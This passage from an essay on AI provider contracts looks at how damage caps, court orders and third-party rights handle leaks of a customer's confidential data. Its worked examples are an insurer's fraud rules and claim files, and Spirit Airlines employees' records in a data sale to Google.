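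The calculation is different for careless leaks, because the provider gains only what it saves on security. If a precaution costs $50,000 a year per customer and cuts the annual chance of a full leak from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves the insurer an average of $100,000 a year and is worth buying. But with damages capped at $2 million, it saves the provider only $20,000 a year. A cap of five years' fees would make the provider's saving equal to the insurer's. Thefts are also much more likely to be discovered than secret training, so an enforceable sum can provide most of the incentive to prevent this kind of leak.

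### What money cannot repair

In OpenAI's agreement, each side acknowledges that leaking the other's confidential information would cause harm "for which damages alone would not be a sufficient remedy", and that the injured side may ask a court for an order. Anthropic and Google also leave customers free to seek one. If the insurer learns that its files are in a dataset for next month's training run, an order could keep them out. But an order cannot make a competitor forget the fraud rules, and it would not undo what Brown calls a knowledge leak once the rules had improved a shared model. The insurer would have to invent new ways of spotting fraud, and $10 million might or might not pay for that.

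The other lasting harm falls on people who never signed the contract. Google's terms give no rights to third parties, so a claimant cannot enforce them. European claimants can sue under the GDPR, and some Americans can rely on state laws. But if the provider pays the insurer $25 for a leaked file, an ordinary contract does not require the insurer to pass any of it on to the person whose medical report was in the file.

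Spirit's employees were in a similar position, because the airline was selling records of their work and they had no part in the sale. According to Fortune (2026), the flight attendants' union told the court that the employees' data was "far more confidential than the customer data" but had much weaker protection. The union withdrew its objection after Google agreed to leave out medical records, drug tests and disciplinary files, and to let an independent assessor check the removal of identifying details. The employees won these terms because they had a union, because 121 members of Congress criticised the sale, and because bankruptcy law required a judge to approve it in public. People named in an insurer's claim files normally aren't told that a provider holds those files, and they have no hearing at which to object.

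A contract could give them some help by reserving part of any payment for the people affected, as the VA does. That money would pay for credit monitoring and replacement bank cards, but it would do little for a claimant whose employer had already read about their psychiatric diagnosis.
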